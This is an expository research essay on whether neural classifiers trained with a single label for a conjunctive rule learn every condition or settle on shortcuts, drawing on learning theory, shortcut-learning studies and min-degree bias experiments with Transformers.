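# Do neural classifiers learn each condition of a conjunctive rule, or only a shortcut to the combined label?

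## The question and the terms needed to ask it

A neural classifier is a network of simple computing units that maps an input, such as a picture or a passage of text, to one of a few labels. Many labels depend on several conditions. For example, a filter might have to flag a message only if it names a private person and also gives that person's address. A rule like this, which gives a positive label only when all of its conditions hold, is called a conjunctive rule. Each training example often has just one label, for the rule as a whole. The network may then learn to respond to every condition, or it may learn some other rule that gives the same labels on the training examples but different labels on new kinds of input.

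### Red and square

Suppose each picture shows one shape, either a square or a circle, coloured red or blue, and the rule is "red and square". Condition A is that the shape is red, and condition B is that it is a square. Every picture falls into one of four cells: red squares (both true), red circles (only A true), blue squares (only B true) and blue circles (both false). The combined label is positive for red squares and negative for the other three cells. Condition labels would carry more information because they would record separately whether the shape is red and whether it is a square.

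Red circles and blue squares are near misses, negative examples that violate exactly one condition. They are useful because, for instance, only the shape can account for a red circle's negative label. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) traces the term to the AI researcher Patrick Winston, whose 1970 dissertation used it for a training sample that was very like the target concept but differed from it in a few points that mattered. Winston worked with a small world of toy blocks and assumed a teacher who picked such samples on purpose, but most training sets are made without such a teacher.

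Training starts from a network with random weights, the adjustable numbers on its connections. The network turns each training picture into an output between 0 and 1, and a loss function measures how far that output is from the label. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change with each weight, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nothing in the procedure refers to colour or shape. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same point about a network that learns to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The network receives pictures and labels but no information about what defines either kind of bird, so a rule about the water in the background can lower the loss, just as a rule about the bird can.

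Researchers then test the network on pictures it has not seen. An in-distribution test uses new examples from the same source as the training set, usually a random part of the same collection. An out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ from the training set in some systematic way. For rules with several conditions, the obvious way is to pair familiar parts in new combinations. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a study of robot controllers that follow spoken or written instructions, keeps the training pairs of instruction and visual cue in its in-distribution test and pairs them differently in its out-of-distribution test. With coloured shapes, an experimenter can use blue squares only in the test, which makes them a held-out combination. Classifying them correctly would be compositional generalisation, the ability to respond correctly to new combinations of familiar parts.

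### Four ways to fit the labels without the rule

Suppose that the trained network labels every training picture correctly. At least four kinds of rule besides the intended one could produce that result.

The network could ignore one condition. If it classifies every red shape as positive, it is right in three of the four cells and wrong only on red circles, which add little to the training loss if they are rare and nothing if there are none.

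The network could also learn an extra condition. If every red square in the training set happens to be large, then "red, square and large" fits the data as well as "red and square", and a network that learns the longer rule will reject small red squares later.

Memorising is a little harder to define. With two yes-or-no conditions and all four cells in the training set, a list of the cells and their labels is the same as the rule. The list fails when a cell is missing from it, or when its entries are finer than the cells ("large red square, top left") and a new picture matches none of them. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) uses the word in this finer sense, for a response to the conjunction of all of an input's components. Such a list can be the shortest description that fits a small training set. In an example from *Recursive Language Models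 Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the training set has only two positive strings, and listing them is shorter than stating the general rule, but the list rejects every longer string that the rule would accept.

Finally, the network could use a spurious feature, a property that correlates with the label in training but is not part of the rule. For example, if a different program produced the positive pictures and left a thin white border around each one, the network could classify the pictures by the border alone, without using colour or shape.

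| What the network computes | Red square (both true) | Red circle (A only) | Blue square (B only) | Blue circle (both false) | Fits all training labels when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intended rule | positive | negative | negative | negative | always |
| "Red" (drops B) | positive | positive | negative | negative | the training set has no red circles |
| "Red, square and large" (adds a condition) | positive only if large | negative | negative | negative | every red square in training is large |
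| A list of the combinations in training | positive if listed, otherwise open | negative if listed, otherwise open | negative if listed, otherwise open | negative if listed, otherwise open | always |
| "White border" (spurious feature) | positive only with a border | positive only with a border | positive only with a border | positive only with a border | all red squares have the border and no other picture does |

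"Open" means that the training labels don't constrain the answer. In open cases, the network's behavior depends on how it treats inputs that resemble several entries at once.

Relying on red alone is a different mistake from relying on the border, although in both cases one property stands in for the whole rule. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes the two kinds of feature with two quantities. The probability of necessity is the chance that a positive example would lose its label if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a negative example without the feature would become positive if it gained it. Redness has necessity 1, because a red square that turns blue is no longer positive. If blue squares and blue circles are equally common, its sufficiency is one half. The border scores 0 on both. A good classifier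 should therefore ignore the border but use colour, and one that relies on red alone errs by leaving out shape. The distinction matters for repairs because Joshi and colleagues found that deleting a necessary feature from a language model's internal representation hurt its performance significantly. They call both kinds of feature spurious because neither is sufficient. By that definition, every condition of a conjunctive rule would be spurious, so it seems clearer to keep the word for features like the border.

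### Stars, moons and the definition of a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a well-known example of a training set that fits more than one rule. They trained a small network with three fully connected layers to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted class.

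At least three rules fitted the training pictures: one about shape, one about the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and one about location. The network learned the location rule, which is not simple to put into words because neither top versus bottom nor left versus right separates the classes on its own. *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version of the paper that members of the same team wrote for The Gradient, concludes that location and shape were both valid solutions, so there was no reason to expect the network to learn one rather than the other. That is true of the data, but when the data fit both rules, the network's architecture and training procedure determine which one it learns. A footnote in the original paper notes that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not have learned the location rule.

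A much larger experiment of the same design supports this. In the Redwood Research post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, researchers trained a small language model to distinguish two of the four combinations of a pair of text properties, such as Spanish code and English prose. Any rule that used either property fitted the labels. On the two held-out combinations, Spanish prose and English code, the model sorted the texts by language. The researchers tested 663 pairs built from 37 properties and gave each property a single strength score. These scores correctly predicted which property the fine-tuned model would follow in 92.4% of the pairs not used to fit them. The post's writer puts the odds that the overall story is correct at around 80%, but such predictable results make an arbitrary choice unlikely.

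Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on in-distribution tests and fails on out-of-distribution ones, where the intended rule would succeed. There are narrower definitions, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) remarks that the field still has no unified one. Two of the narrower ones fit conjunctive rules badly:

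- *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) counts a feature as spurious if, in training but not in later use, it carries information about the label that the core features lack. When colour and shape fix the label completely, no feature can carry anything extra, so even a border around every red square would not qualify.
- *Navigating Shortcuts* has no trouble with the border. It calls any correlation between the label and an irrelevant feature spurious, however strong, and speaks of a shortcut when a model relies on it. But redness is relevant to "red and square", so a network that drops the shape condition would be taking no shortcut at all.

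The broad definition covers both cases: a shortcut is a rule that fits the training distribution and departs from the intended rule elsewhere.

A shortcut does not necessarily cause errors on new data. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) analyzes a model with one reliable feature and one unreliable one, and distinguishes three claims: the unreliable feature predicts the label in training, training selects a rule that uses this feature, and that rule fails on new data. The same trained model can fail on one new data source while its shortcut does no harm on another. For example, if all red squares in the new data have white borders and nothing else does, a network that relies only on the border will still identify the red squares correctly.

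### Three senses of "the network has learned condition A"

So far "learned" has referred to a network's outputs. In this behavioural sense, a network has learned that the shape must be red if its output responds correctly when only the colour changes. Testing this takes two checks. Recolouring a red square blue should turn the output from positive to negative, and recolouring a red circle blue should leave it negative. A network that labels every red shape positive passes the first check but fails the second.

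Behavioural tests have a weakness too, because a test picture or sentence may be hard for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. Joshi and colleagues examined a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another and might use high word overlap as a shortcut. On high-overlap pairs where the correct answer was "does not follow", the model scored 93.6% when the pairs came from the dataset it had trained on, and 56.2% when they came from a purpose-built test set. The purpose-built pairs also required the model to understand passives and words like "probably", which were rare in training, so the low score does not measure the effect of the shortcut alone.

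A second sense concerns what an observer can read from the network's internal state. Researchers record the network's activations (the values of its internal units) and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the shape is red. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but learning may have little to do with it. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) could read an object's colour perfectly from the upper layers of two standard image networks that were untrained. Probes in the synthetic tests of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) also recovered, with high accuracy, properties that the task did not need.

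In the third sense, the network uses the condition to compute its output. To establish this, researchers have to change the network's activations and observe the effect on the output. They can remove information about the condition, as *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does, or copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied both probes and copying to one network and got different results. Their network was a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and keeps a list of activations for each patch, plus one summary list that feeds the final answer. They trained it to count between one and ten black shapes, which it did without error on the test pictures. They then ran it on pairs of pictures, such as one with two shapes and one with a single shape, and copied the activations of one patch from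 the first run into the second. In the last layers, probes could read the total count from the patches that held shapes with over 90% accuracy, but copying those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same patches, but copying changed the answer from one to two. The network plainly used the count somewhere, but the experiment shows that the output need not depend on the count at a place where a probe can read it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, report a similar gap for a truth probe in a language model.

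An analyst can also make the opposite error and conclude that a network has not learned a property when it has. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to classify inputs by an easy property and, separately, by a hard one, and got both right on every test example. In its last hidden layer, the easy property explained over half of the variation in the activations, and the hard one only about 5%. An analyst who looked at the main patterns of activity could easily miss the hard property.

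Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that if changing a component changes the behaviour, the component matters, but several accounts of what it does may still fit. Networks that compute "red or square" and "red and square" both use colour, but the first gets both near misses wrong. A network with a long enough list of memorised combinations passes the recolouring test on every picture in the list, even if no part of it responds to red as such.

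## What labels for the whole rule can and cannot teach

A combined label carries information about a condition only when that condition decides the answer. If the rule is "red and square", a blue circle fails both conditions, so its label would still be negative if the rule were only "red" or only "square". Only near misses, which fail exactly one condition, isolate that condition. A blue square is a near miss for colour, so how much accuracy a network loses by ignoring colour depends on how many blue squares there are.

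### What it costs to drop a condition

A network whose output depends on A alone is wrong only on A-only examples, so its error rate equals their share of the data. Likewise, a network that uses B alone has an error rate equal to the B-only share. A network that computes "A or B" is wrong on both kinds of near miss, so its error rate is the sum of their shares. A network that always answers "no" is wrong only on the positives.

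These shares depend on how the dataset was built. Suppose half the examples are positive and the negatives come from ordinary inputs, in which each condition holds independently with probability p. With two conditions, only A holds in p(1 − p)/(1 − p²) = p/(1 + p) of the negatives, and in half that fraction of all examples.

If conditions A and B are independent and each holds half the time, the three kinds of negative example are equally common. In a dataset balanced between positives and negatives, examples that meet only A then make up 1/3 of the negatives and 1/6 of the data. A network that ignores B gets these examples wrong, so it is right only 83% of the time, and its builder would probably notice.

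If A and B are independent and each holds in only 1% of inputs, nearly all negatives fail both conditions, and only 1 in 101 satisfies A but not B. When half the examples are positive, a classifier that ignores B therefore misclassifies 1/202 of all examples, or about 0.5%. Even a classifier that learns "A or B" misclassifies only about 1%.

A long rule has a similar effect even when no condition is rare. Ten fair conditions (each true half the time) have 1,024 combinations, of which 1,023 are negative and equally common. A network that ignores one condition is wrong only on the combination where that condition fails and the other nine hold. That combination makes up 1/1023 of the negatives, or about 0.05% of all examples when half are positive. A network that ignores d conditions is wrong on 2^d − 1 combinations, so it can ignore four and still be right on 99.3% of examples.

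| | Two fair conditions | Two conditions, each true in 1% of inputs | Ten fair conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error from dropping one condition, share of negatives | 1/3 | 1/101 | 1/1023 |
| Error from dropping one condition, share of all examples | 16.7% | 0.50% | 0.05% |
| Error of "at least one condition holds", share of all examples | 33.3% | 0.99% | 49.95% |
| Error of "always no", share of all examples | 50% | 50% | 50% |
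| Random test examples needed for a 95% chance of one that exposes a given dropped condition | 17 | 604 | 6,128 |

An error rate of 0.5% can matter a great deal in use. In the earlier example, the filter should flag messages that contain both a private person's name and their address. If each condition holds independently in 1% of messages, a filter that flags every message with an address is right on 99.5% of the balanced data. In ordinary traffic, it flags one message in a hundred, and 99 out of 100 flags are wrong. The two conditions surely occur together more often than this in real messages, so the example is somewhat extreme.

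Balancing the data does little to stop a network from ignoring a condition. In ordinary traffic, a network that always answers no is wrong on one message in 10,000, and one that ignores a condition is wrong on 99 in 10,000. Making half the examples positive raises the first error rate to 50% but roughly halves the second, so training penalises ignoring a condition even less than before.

### How large a test would have to be

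A test set from the same source has, on average, the same share of examples in each cell as the training set, so a network that ignores B again has an expected error equal to the A-only share. If that share is 0.5%, a score of 99.5% could come from this network or from one that uses both conditions but misreads one picture in 200 because of blur. A larger test set would measure the error more precisely, but the score alone still couldn't distinguish the two networks.

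The pattern of errors can separate them, but only if the test set contains A-only examples. If these make up a share q of the source, the chance that n random examples include none of them is (1 − q)^n, which falls below 5% once n reaches about 3/q. For the ten-condition rule, a test set of 1,000 random examples has a 61% chance of containing no example that could expose a given dropped condition. Covering all ten kinds of near miss with 95% probability takes about 10,800 random examples, and getting an average of ten examples of each kind takes more than 20,000. A tester who can choose examples by condition needs only 100 to get ten of each kind, but this requires condition labels, at least for the test set. If the source contains no A-only examples, random testing cannot expose the dropped condition, however many examples are drawn.

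Researchers call the general problem underspecification. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites work by D'Amour and colleagues in which training pipelines produced predictors that scored equally on held-out data but behaved differently under stress tests. It then formalises the smallest stress test that can decide between two candidate models. A single red circle would distinguish a network that learned "red" from one that learned "red and square", if both followed their rules perfectly. Underspecification also affects comparisons between models. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a paper on medical imaging, adds a term for variation between random seeds (the arbitrary starting points of training runs), which raises the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another.

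Under the standard mathematical theory of learning, a learner can succeed even if it drops some conditions. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, defined learning to allow a small error. In the usual modern version, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its rule disagrees with the true one on at most a share ε of examples from the training distribution. With ε at 1%, a learner that returned "A" in the rare-condition case would have succeeded. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains that the definition allows error because exact learning might require seeing every possible input to rule out very rare corner cases.

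Valiant illustrated the point with an urn of marbles of S different types. By his bound, about 200(S + 4.6) random draws are enough to ensure, with probability above 99%, that the types still undrawn make up less than 1% of the marbles. For four types, that is roughly 1,700 draws. The guarantee covers nearly all the marbles but not every type, so a rare near miss, like a rare type of marble, may never be drawn. A builder can rule out a dropped condition by lowering ε, here 1%, below the near miss's share, but the sample needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε.

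In *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning*, Kearns, Li and colleagues illustrate what this standard measures with a rule for recognising lions: mammal, large, has claws, has four legs. They note that if the only animals in the data live in a circus, "has claws" alone might be enough to pick out the lions. They write that such formulae are "not intended as Platonic descriptions of categories". This is reasonable if the classifier is used only on animals like those in the circus.

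### The rules that remain

*Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) described a way to track the version space, which is the set of all candidate rules consistent with the positive and negative examples so far. Each new example removes the candidates that conflict with it.

Two conditions define four cells, which can be labelled yes or no in 16 ways. One labelled example from each cell rules out everything except the intended rule, "red and square". If the training data has no blue squares, "square" fits as well. If it has neither kind of near miss, four rules fit, namely "red and square", "red", "square" and "red or square". Since every rule that fits has zero training error, the network and its training determine which one it learns, as with the stars and moons.

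The set of rules that fit the data can be very large, but for many classes of rule, two boundaries are enough to describe it. The lecture slides for Mitchell's textbook define these as the most specific and the most general rules in the set, with every other member in between. If the candidate rules are conjunctions of colour and shape, and the data contain only red squares (labelled positive) and blue circles (labelled negative), the specific boundary is "red and square" and the general boundary consists of two rules, "red" and "square". If size is also a candidate condition and every red square is large, the specific boundary becomes "red, square and large". Rules with extra conditions therefore lie toward the specific boundary, and those with missing conditions toward the general one.

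Positive examples can shrink this set much faster than negative ones. *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework* (2025) considers a case with five yes-or-no properties, where a conjunction can require each property to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, giving 3^5 = 243 candidates. One positive example rules out every conjunction with a requirement the example doesn't meet, which leaves 2^5 = 32 candidates. One negative example rules out only the 32 conjunctions that would have accepted it, which leaves 211. A learner can tell from a negative example that at least one requirement wasn't met, but usually not which one.

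### Elimination adds conditions

Valiant's elimination algorithm uses only positive examples, which give stronger evidence than negatives. He stated it for a wider class of formulas, of which plain conjunctions are the simplest case. The algorithm starts with a rule that requires every property and its opposite, so no example can satisfy it. For each positive example, it then deletes the requirements that the example fails.

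In the lion example of Kearns and colleagues, the algorithm deletes "can fly", "has wings" and "can speak" after seeing the first lion. It deletes "has mane" after a lion without a mane, and "is wild" after a circus lion. It never deletes a condition of the true rule, such as "is a mammal", because every positive example satisfies all of them. It errs only by keeping a requirement that it should have deleted, such as "is large" if the sample contains no very small lions.

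Kearns and colleagues bound the number of positives needed to learn the rule by elimination. With n properties, there are 2n possible requirements. Suppose an unneeded requirement fails in at least a share ε/2n of positives. The chance that it survives B random positives is at most e^(−Bε/2n), so the chance that any such requirement survives is at most 2n times that. Setting this limit to δ, the allowed chance of failure, gives B = (2n/ε)(ln 2n + ln 1/δ). Any other unneeded requirements that survive fail so rarely that together they reject less than a share ε of positives. For ten properties, 1% error and 95% confidence, the bound is about 12,000 positive examples.

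Valiant notes that the rule learned by elimination never accepts a negative example but may reject a few positive ones. A network that drops a condition can accept negative examples. Suppose the rule is "red and square" and all red squares in training are large. Elimination will later reject small red squares, while a network that learned only "red" will accept them but will also accept red circles.

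A learned rule can contain many added conditions when positives are scarce. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) considers rules over 100 variables, each of which is true or false with equal probability. When the true rule has 20 or more conditions, elimination almost always returns its starting rule, with all 100 conditions. A random input satisfies 20 conditions only about once in a million draws, so the algorithm sees practically no positives and deletes nothing. The returned rule is still very accurate on such inputs, because both it and the true rule label almost all of them negative.

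*Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* (Haussler, 1986) compares the most specific conjunction with a greedy method that starts with no conditions. At each step, the greedy method considers the properties that all positives share and adds the one that excludes the most remaining negatives. It stops when no negatives remain. Suppose the rule is "red and square" and all the negatives are blue circles. The method adds either "red" or "square" and then stops, so it leaves out the other condition. If it has added only "red", a single red circle among the negatives forces it to add "square" too. A blue square likewise forces it to add "red" if it has added only "square". A neural network does not have to fit every negative, so it may still ignore a condition when the training set contains a few of these near misses.

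Preferring short rules greatly reduces the data needed when most attributes are irrelevant. Haussler's bound on the number of examples grows at least linearly with the number of attributes for the most specific conjunction, but only logarithmically for the shortest consistent one. Finding the shortest conjunction is computationally hard, but the greedy method approximates it efficiently. However, the same preference drops a real condition when no example shows the need for it. Some learners drop conditions on purpose. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) describes a variant by Kearns and Vazirani that keeps a condition only if it is not harmful and is significant, meaning that it fails often enough to affect the error. The learner can therefore drop a condition that almost always holds in the data and still meet its accuracy target.

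### Required, or merely constant

Suppose the rule is "red and square", and every red square in the training set is large. Every positive example is then red, square and large, so adding more large red squares can't show which of these properties the rule requires. Changing only the size shows that the rule doesn't require large, because a small red square is still labelled positive. A large blue square is labelled negative, so the rule does require red. A small blue square is much less useful, because its negative label could be due to its colour, its size or both.

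Kearns and colleagues report a proof that no algorithm can learn conjunctions, under their definition of learning, from negative examples alone. A near miss is informative because the learner has a positive example to compare it with.

Winston's program, for which he introduced the near miss, made this comparison explicitly. Minsky and Papert (1971) describe in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* how it learned what an arch is from a few scenes. The program first stored a description of one arch as a network of objects and relations. The teacher then showed it a similar structure whose two supports touched, and told it that this was not an arch. The program found the difference between the two descriptions and marked contact between the supports as forbidden. In a third scene, also not an arch, the supports did not hold up the top block, so the program marked support as required.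 Finally, the teacher showed it an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick, and the program widened its description to allow any prism there.

A recitation published by MIT OpenCourseWare gives a simpler case for the same program. Every example lamp is blue, but the program can make blue a requirement only after it is given a near miss, a red lamp that matches its model in every other way. *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* describes a later program, ALIGN, that searches for its own near misses by analogy instead of relying on a teacher to choose them.

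*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) shows how many examples an ideal teacher needs when the learner considers only conjunctions and may pick any one that fits the examples. A rule with r conditions and at least one irrelevant property requires r + 2 examples. Two are positives that agree on the required properties and differ on all the others, which rules out every irrelevant property. The other r are near misses, each of which breaks one condition and otherwise matches the first positive. For "red and square", with size as the irrelevant property, a small red square, a large red square, a small red circle and a small blue square are enough.

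Their proof that fewer than r negatives are not enough also shows how a learner can miss a condition. Suppose there are only r − 1 negatives. Each fails at least one required condition, so a rule that combines one such condition per negative rejects all the negatives and accepts all the positives. This rule has at most r − 1 conditions, so it lacks at least one of the r conditions in the true rule. It still fits however many positives the teacher adds.

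A learner that can ask for labels doesn't need the teacher. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) gives the procedure for rules without negated conditions. The learner starts from the input in which every property is true, switches off one property at a time, and asks for the label each time. A negative label means the rule requires that property. With ten properties, this takes ten questions, whereas a learner given random examples would need thousands to see all ten near misses.

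These small numbers depend on the learner being restricted to conjunctions, and a neural network is not. Suppose a network is trained on red squares and both near misses, red circles and blue squares. The rule "both red and square, or neither" fits those labels as well as "red and square" does, but a network that computed it would also accept blue circles. Ruling it out requires a labeled blue circle in training, even though a blue circle alone doesn't show which of the two conditions the rule requires.

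## Which rule is learned when a combination is missing from training

When a combination is missing from training, more than one rule can fit the labels. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for yes-or-no inputs, gradient training selects roughly the one that needs the fewest interactions between inputs. If the true rule is conjunctive, the learned rule often leaves out a condition.

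They divide all possible inputs into a seen domain, which supplies the training examples, and an unseen domain, which training omits completely. They assume that the network makes no errors on the seen domain, so any errors must be on the unseen domain. They call this remaining error "generalisation on the unseen". If blue squares are missing from training, the unseen domain contains every blue square, whatever its size, position or other properties.

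### Degree as a measure of simplicity

Let x1 be +1 if the shape is red and −1 if it is blue, and let x2 be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle. If a positive label is 1 and a negative label is 0, then "red and square" is the formula

(1 + x1 + x2 + x1x2)/4.

For a red square, all four terms are 1 and the score is 1. For a blue square, the terms are 1, −1, 1 and −1, so they cancel and the score is 0.

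This formula is the rule's Fourier-Walsh expansion. Every function of ±1 inputs has exactly one such expansion, a weighted sum of products of different inputs. The weight on a product is the average, over all input combinations, of the function's value times that product. Here the function is 1 only for red squares, one of the four combinations, so the weight on x1x2 is 1/4.

The degree of a function is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any term with a non-zero weight. "Square" is (1 + x2)/2, so it has degree 1. "Red and square" has degree 2 because it includes the term x1x2, and a conjunction of n conditions has degree n.

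Abbe and colleagues compare functions by degree profile, because functions of equal degree can still differ. The profile lists the sum of the squared weights at each degree, from the highest degree to the lowest. "Red and square" has the profile (1/16, 1/8, 1/16), and "square" has (0, 1/4, 1/4). The lower profile is the one with the smaller entry at the first place where the two differ. "Square" therefore counts as simpler, although its squared weights have a larger total.

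An interpolator is any function that gives the correct output on every seen input. The min-degree interpolator is the one with the lowest degree profile. There is only one, because if two different interpolators tied for the lowest profile, their average would also fit the data and have an even lower profile.

### What happens to the rule in each gap

Suppose blue squares are missing. Every remaining picture is either red or a circle, so (1 − x1)(1 + x2) is always 0 in training. Multiplying this out gives x1x2 = 1 − x1 + x2. Putting the right-hand side into the formula for "red and square" gives

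(1 + x1 + x2 + 1 − x1 + x2)/4 = (1 + x2)/2.

When blue squares are missing from training, the learned rule is "square". It ignores colour, so a blue square scores 1. If red circles are missing instead, the learned rule is "red", for the same reason.

If both near misses are missing, the training set has only red squares and blue circles. "Red" and "square" both fit, each with the profile (0, 1/4, 1/4). Their average, (2 + x1 + x2)/4, also fits and has a lower profile, (0, 1/8, 1/4), so it is the min-degree interpolator. It is also the average of "red and square" and "red or square", and it gives both near misses a score of exactly 1/2, so the theory does not determine which label they will get. In a real network, the label would depend on small asymmetries, such as one condition being easier to learn than the other.

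If only blue circles are missing from training, the min-degree interpolator is (x1 + x2)/2. It outputs −1 for a blue circle instead of 0, so the value is wrong but the classification is still negative. The rule "both red and square, or neither" also fits the training set, but its formula, (1 + x1x2)/2, has degree 2, so the min-degree bias does not select it.

| Missing from training | Min-degree interpolator | Score in the gap | Effect on the label |
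|---|---|---|---|
| Blue squares | (1 + x2)/2 | 1 | wrong: colour dropped |
| Red circles | (1 + x1)/2 | 1 | wrong: shape dropped |
| Both near misses | (2 + x1 + x2)/4 | 1/2 for each | undecided |
| Blue circles | (x1 + x2)/2 | −1 | correct |
| All blue shapes | (1 + x2)/2 | 1 for squares, 0 for circles | wrong for blue squares: colour dropped |
| Red squares | 0 | 0 | wrong: always negative |

Apart from a lack of positives, then, the harmful gaps for a two-condition rule are the near misses.

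For longer rules, the same algebra shows that if the training set lacks only one near miss, the min-degree interpolator is the conjunction of the other conditions. If the training set has the positives and every near miss but nothing that fails two or more conditions, the score is 1 minus the number of failed conditions, which gives the correct label everywhere. This formula follows from a theorem by Abbe and colleagues that exactly one function of degree r or less matches the target on all inputs with at most r values of −1.

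If the training set for a three-condition rule leaves out only the cell where all three conditions fail, the theorem gives the min-degree interpolator as (1 + x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3)/4, which scores that cell as 1. Oddly, then, adding examples with two failed conditions to the previous training set turns a correct answer for that cell into a wrong one. An image classifier seems very unlikely to behave like this, and if it doesn't, degree is probably not the right measure of simplicity for it.

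The bias toward low degree drops conditions more readily than it adds them. Suppose small red squares are the only combination missing from training, so every red square there is large. The min-degree interpolator accepts small red squares, because any other score for them would add a term to the intended rule that multiplies colour, shape and size. Haussler's greedy method behaves similarly, whereas Valiant's elimination algorithm would have kept "large" as a condition. A perfect spurious feature is much worse. If all red squares have a white border and no other picture does, the min-degree interpolator depends on the border alone, even when the training set contains plenty of both kinds of near miss.

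### Proofs for simple models and experiments on Transformers

Abbe and colleagues prove the bias for three kinds of model. Of these, the random features model bears directly on conjunctions. It is a two-layer network that keeps its random first-layer weights and trains only the output weights. With d inputs, the squared weight on a product of k inputs in a typical random feature shrinks like 1/d^k. Products of many inputs therefore have little weight in the features, and the model needs large output weights to build them. Gradient descent that starts with all output weights at zero finds the solution with the smallest output weights, which is the min-degree interpolator.

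The proof requires the number of features, and then the number of inputs, to grow without limit while the rule depends on a fixed number of inputs. It also requires a suitable activation function (the non-linear step inside each unit). The bias is weaker with ReLU, a very common activation. In one experiment, a ReLU model gave equal weight to a product of three inputs and a product of four that matched it on every training example. This matters little for a rule with two conditions, because the ReLU model still favors single inputs over pairs. Other researchers have separate results on unseen combinations for kernel methods, which are closely related to random features models.

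The other two proofs concern linear networks, one with a separate chain of weights for each input and one with two fully connected layers. A linear network outputs a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so it cannot compute "red and square". The theorems cover only one kind of gap, an input that is always +1 in training. During training, such an input has the same effect as a constant. If the initial weights are small, the constant in the output layer changes quickly while the other parameters are still changing slowly, and the unvarying input ends up with almost no weight. This result supports the case in the table where every training picture is red, but not the other cases. For deeper linear networks, Abbe and colleagues offer a conjecture and a supporting experiment with four layers.

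For Transformers, the evidence is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained a 12-layer encoder-only Transformer, a network whose attention layers let every element of the input draw on every other. The input had 15 variables, and training used every combination of their values in the seen domain. They repeated each experiment ten times. One target was the product x1x2, with the cell where both are −1 left out. The Transformer learned something very close to the min-degree interpolator, x1 + x2 − 1, which gives −3 in the missing cell, where the true answer is +1. Leaving out the same cell would do no harm if the target were a conjunction.

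They also tested a majority vote among three voters, in which voters 1 and 2 never both vote no in training. With votes coded as ±1, the majority is (x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3)/2. Because x1x2 equals x1 + x2 − 1 throughout training, the product of all three votes can give way to smaller products, and the min-degree interpolator is

(x1 + x2 + 2x3 − x1x3 − x2x3)/2.

When voters 1 and 2 both vote no, the majority is no regardless of how voter 3 votes. But the sign of the interpolator's output matches voter 3's vote in these cases, so the interpolator is wrong whenever voter 3 votes yes.

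Abbe and colleagues hid the three votes among 40 inputs and trained four kinds of model on 32,768 random examples. The random features model learned the min-degree interpolator, and the Transformer learned the same function mixed with a little of the true rule. A multilayer perceptron (a fully connected network, here with four hidden layers) and a mean-field network (a very wide two-layer network with a different scaling of its output) kept more of the three-way product. None of the four recovered the true rule. They showed no preference for symmetry, which might have led them to the true rule because that rule, unlike the interpolator, treats all voters alike.

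### Leaks and exceptions

Abbe and colleagues use the term leakage for the presence of the intended rule in what a network learns alongside the min-degree interpolator. If the output weights the intended rule by α and the min-degree interpolator by 1 − α, a network that has never seen a blue square gives it a score of 1 − α and labels it correctly only if α is above 1/2. For the perceptron learning x1x2, larger learning rates (longer steps in gradient descent) increased leakage, but it stayed below 1/2 in every run, and training failed at rates above 0.2. If conjunctions behave similarly, leakage makes the network less confident about blue squares, but the network still mislabels them.

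A more serious exception, involving the AND rule itself, appears in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), which describes a Transformer trained on the conjunction of 20 bits. In training, half the examples had all 20 bits true and the other half had one false bit among the first 15, so the last five bits were always true. The test set was also half positives, but the false bit in each negative was one of the last five. The min-degree interpolator ignores those five bits and would have scored 50%, while the Transformer scored 100%.

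*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* explains the result by the length of the program a Transformer would need. One attention layer can search the whole input for a false bit, but having to ignore the last five bits would complicate the program. Neither the explanation nor the experimental result holds for multilayer perceptrons.

Abbe and colleagues reply that this is a boundary case, because all 20 inputs belong to the rule. They tested a product of four inputs, one of which was always +1 in training. When those four were the only inputs, the Transformer almost recovered the true product, but after they added a few irrelevant inputs, it moved quickly to the min-degree interpolator. Images contain many irrelevant properties, so their reply is fairly persuasive for image classifiers.

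There is another reason to doubt that the 20-bit result carries over to pictures. A false bit is the same symbol at every position, so what the Transformer learns about it at position 3 can help at position 18. "Blue" and "circle" have no such common form, so a network that learns to reject circles learns nothing about detecting blue.

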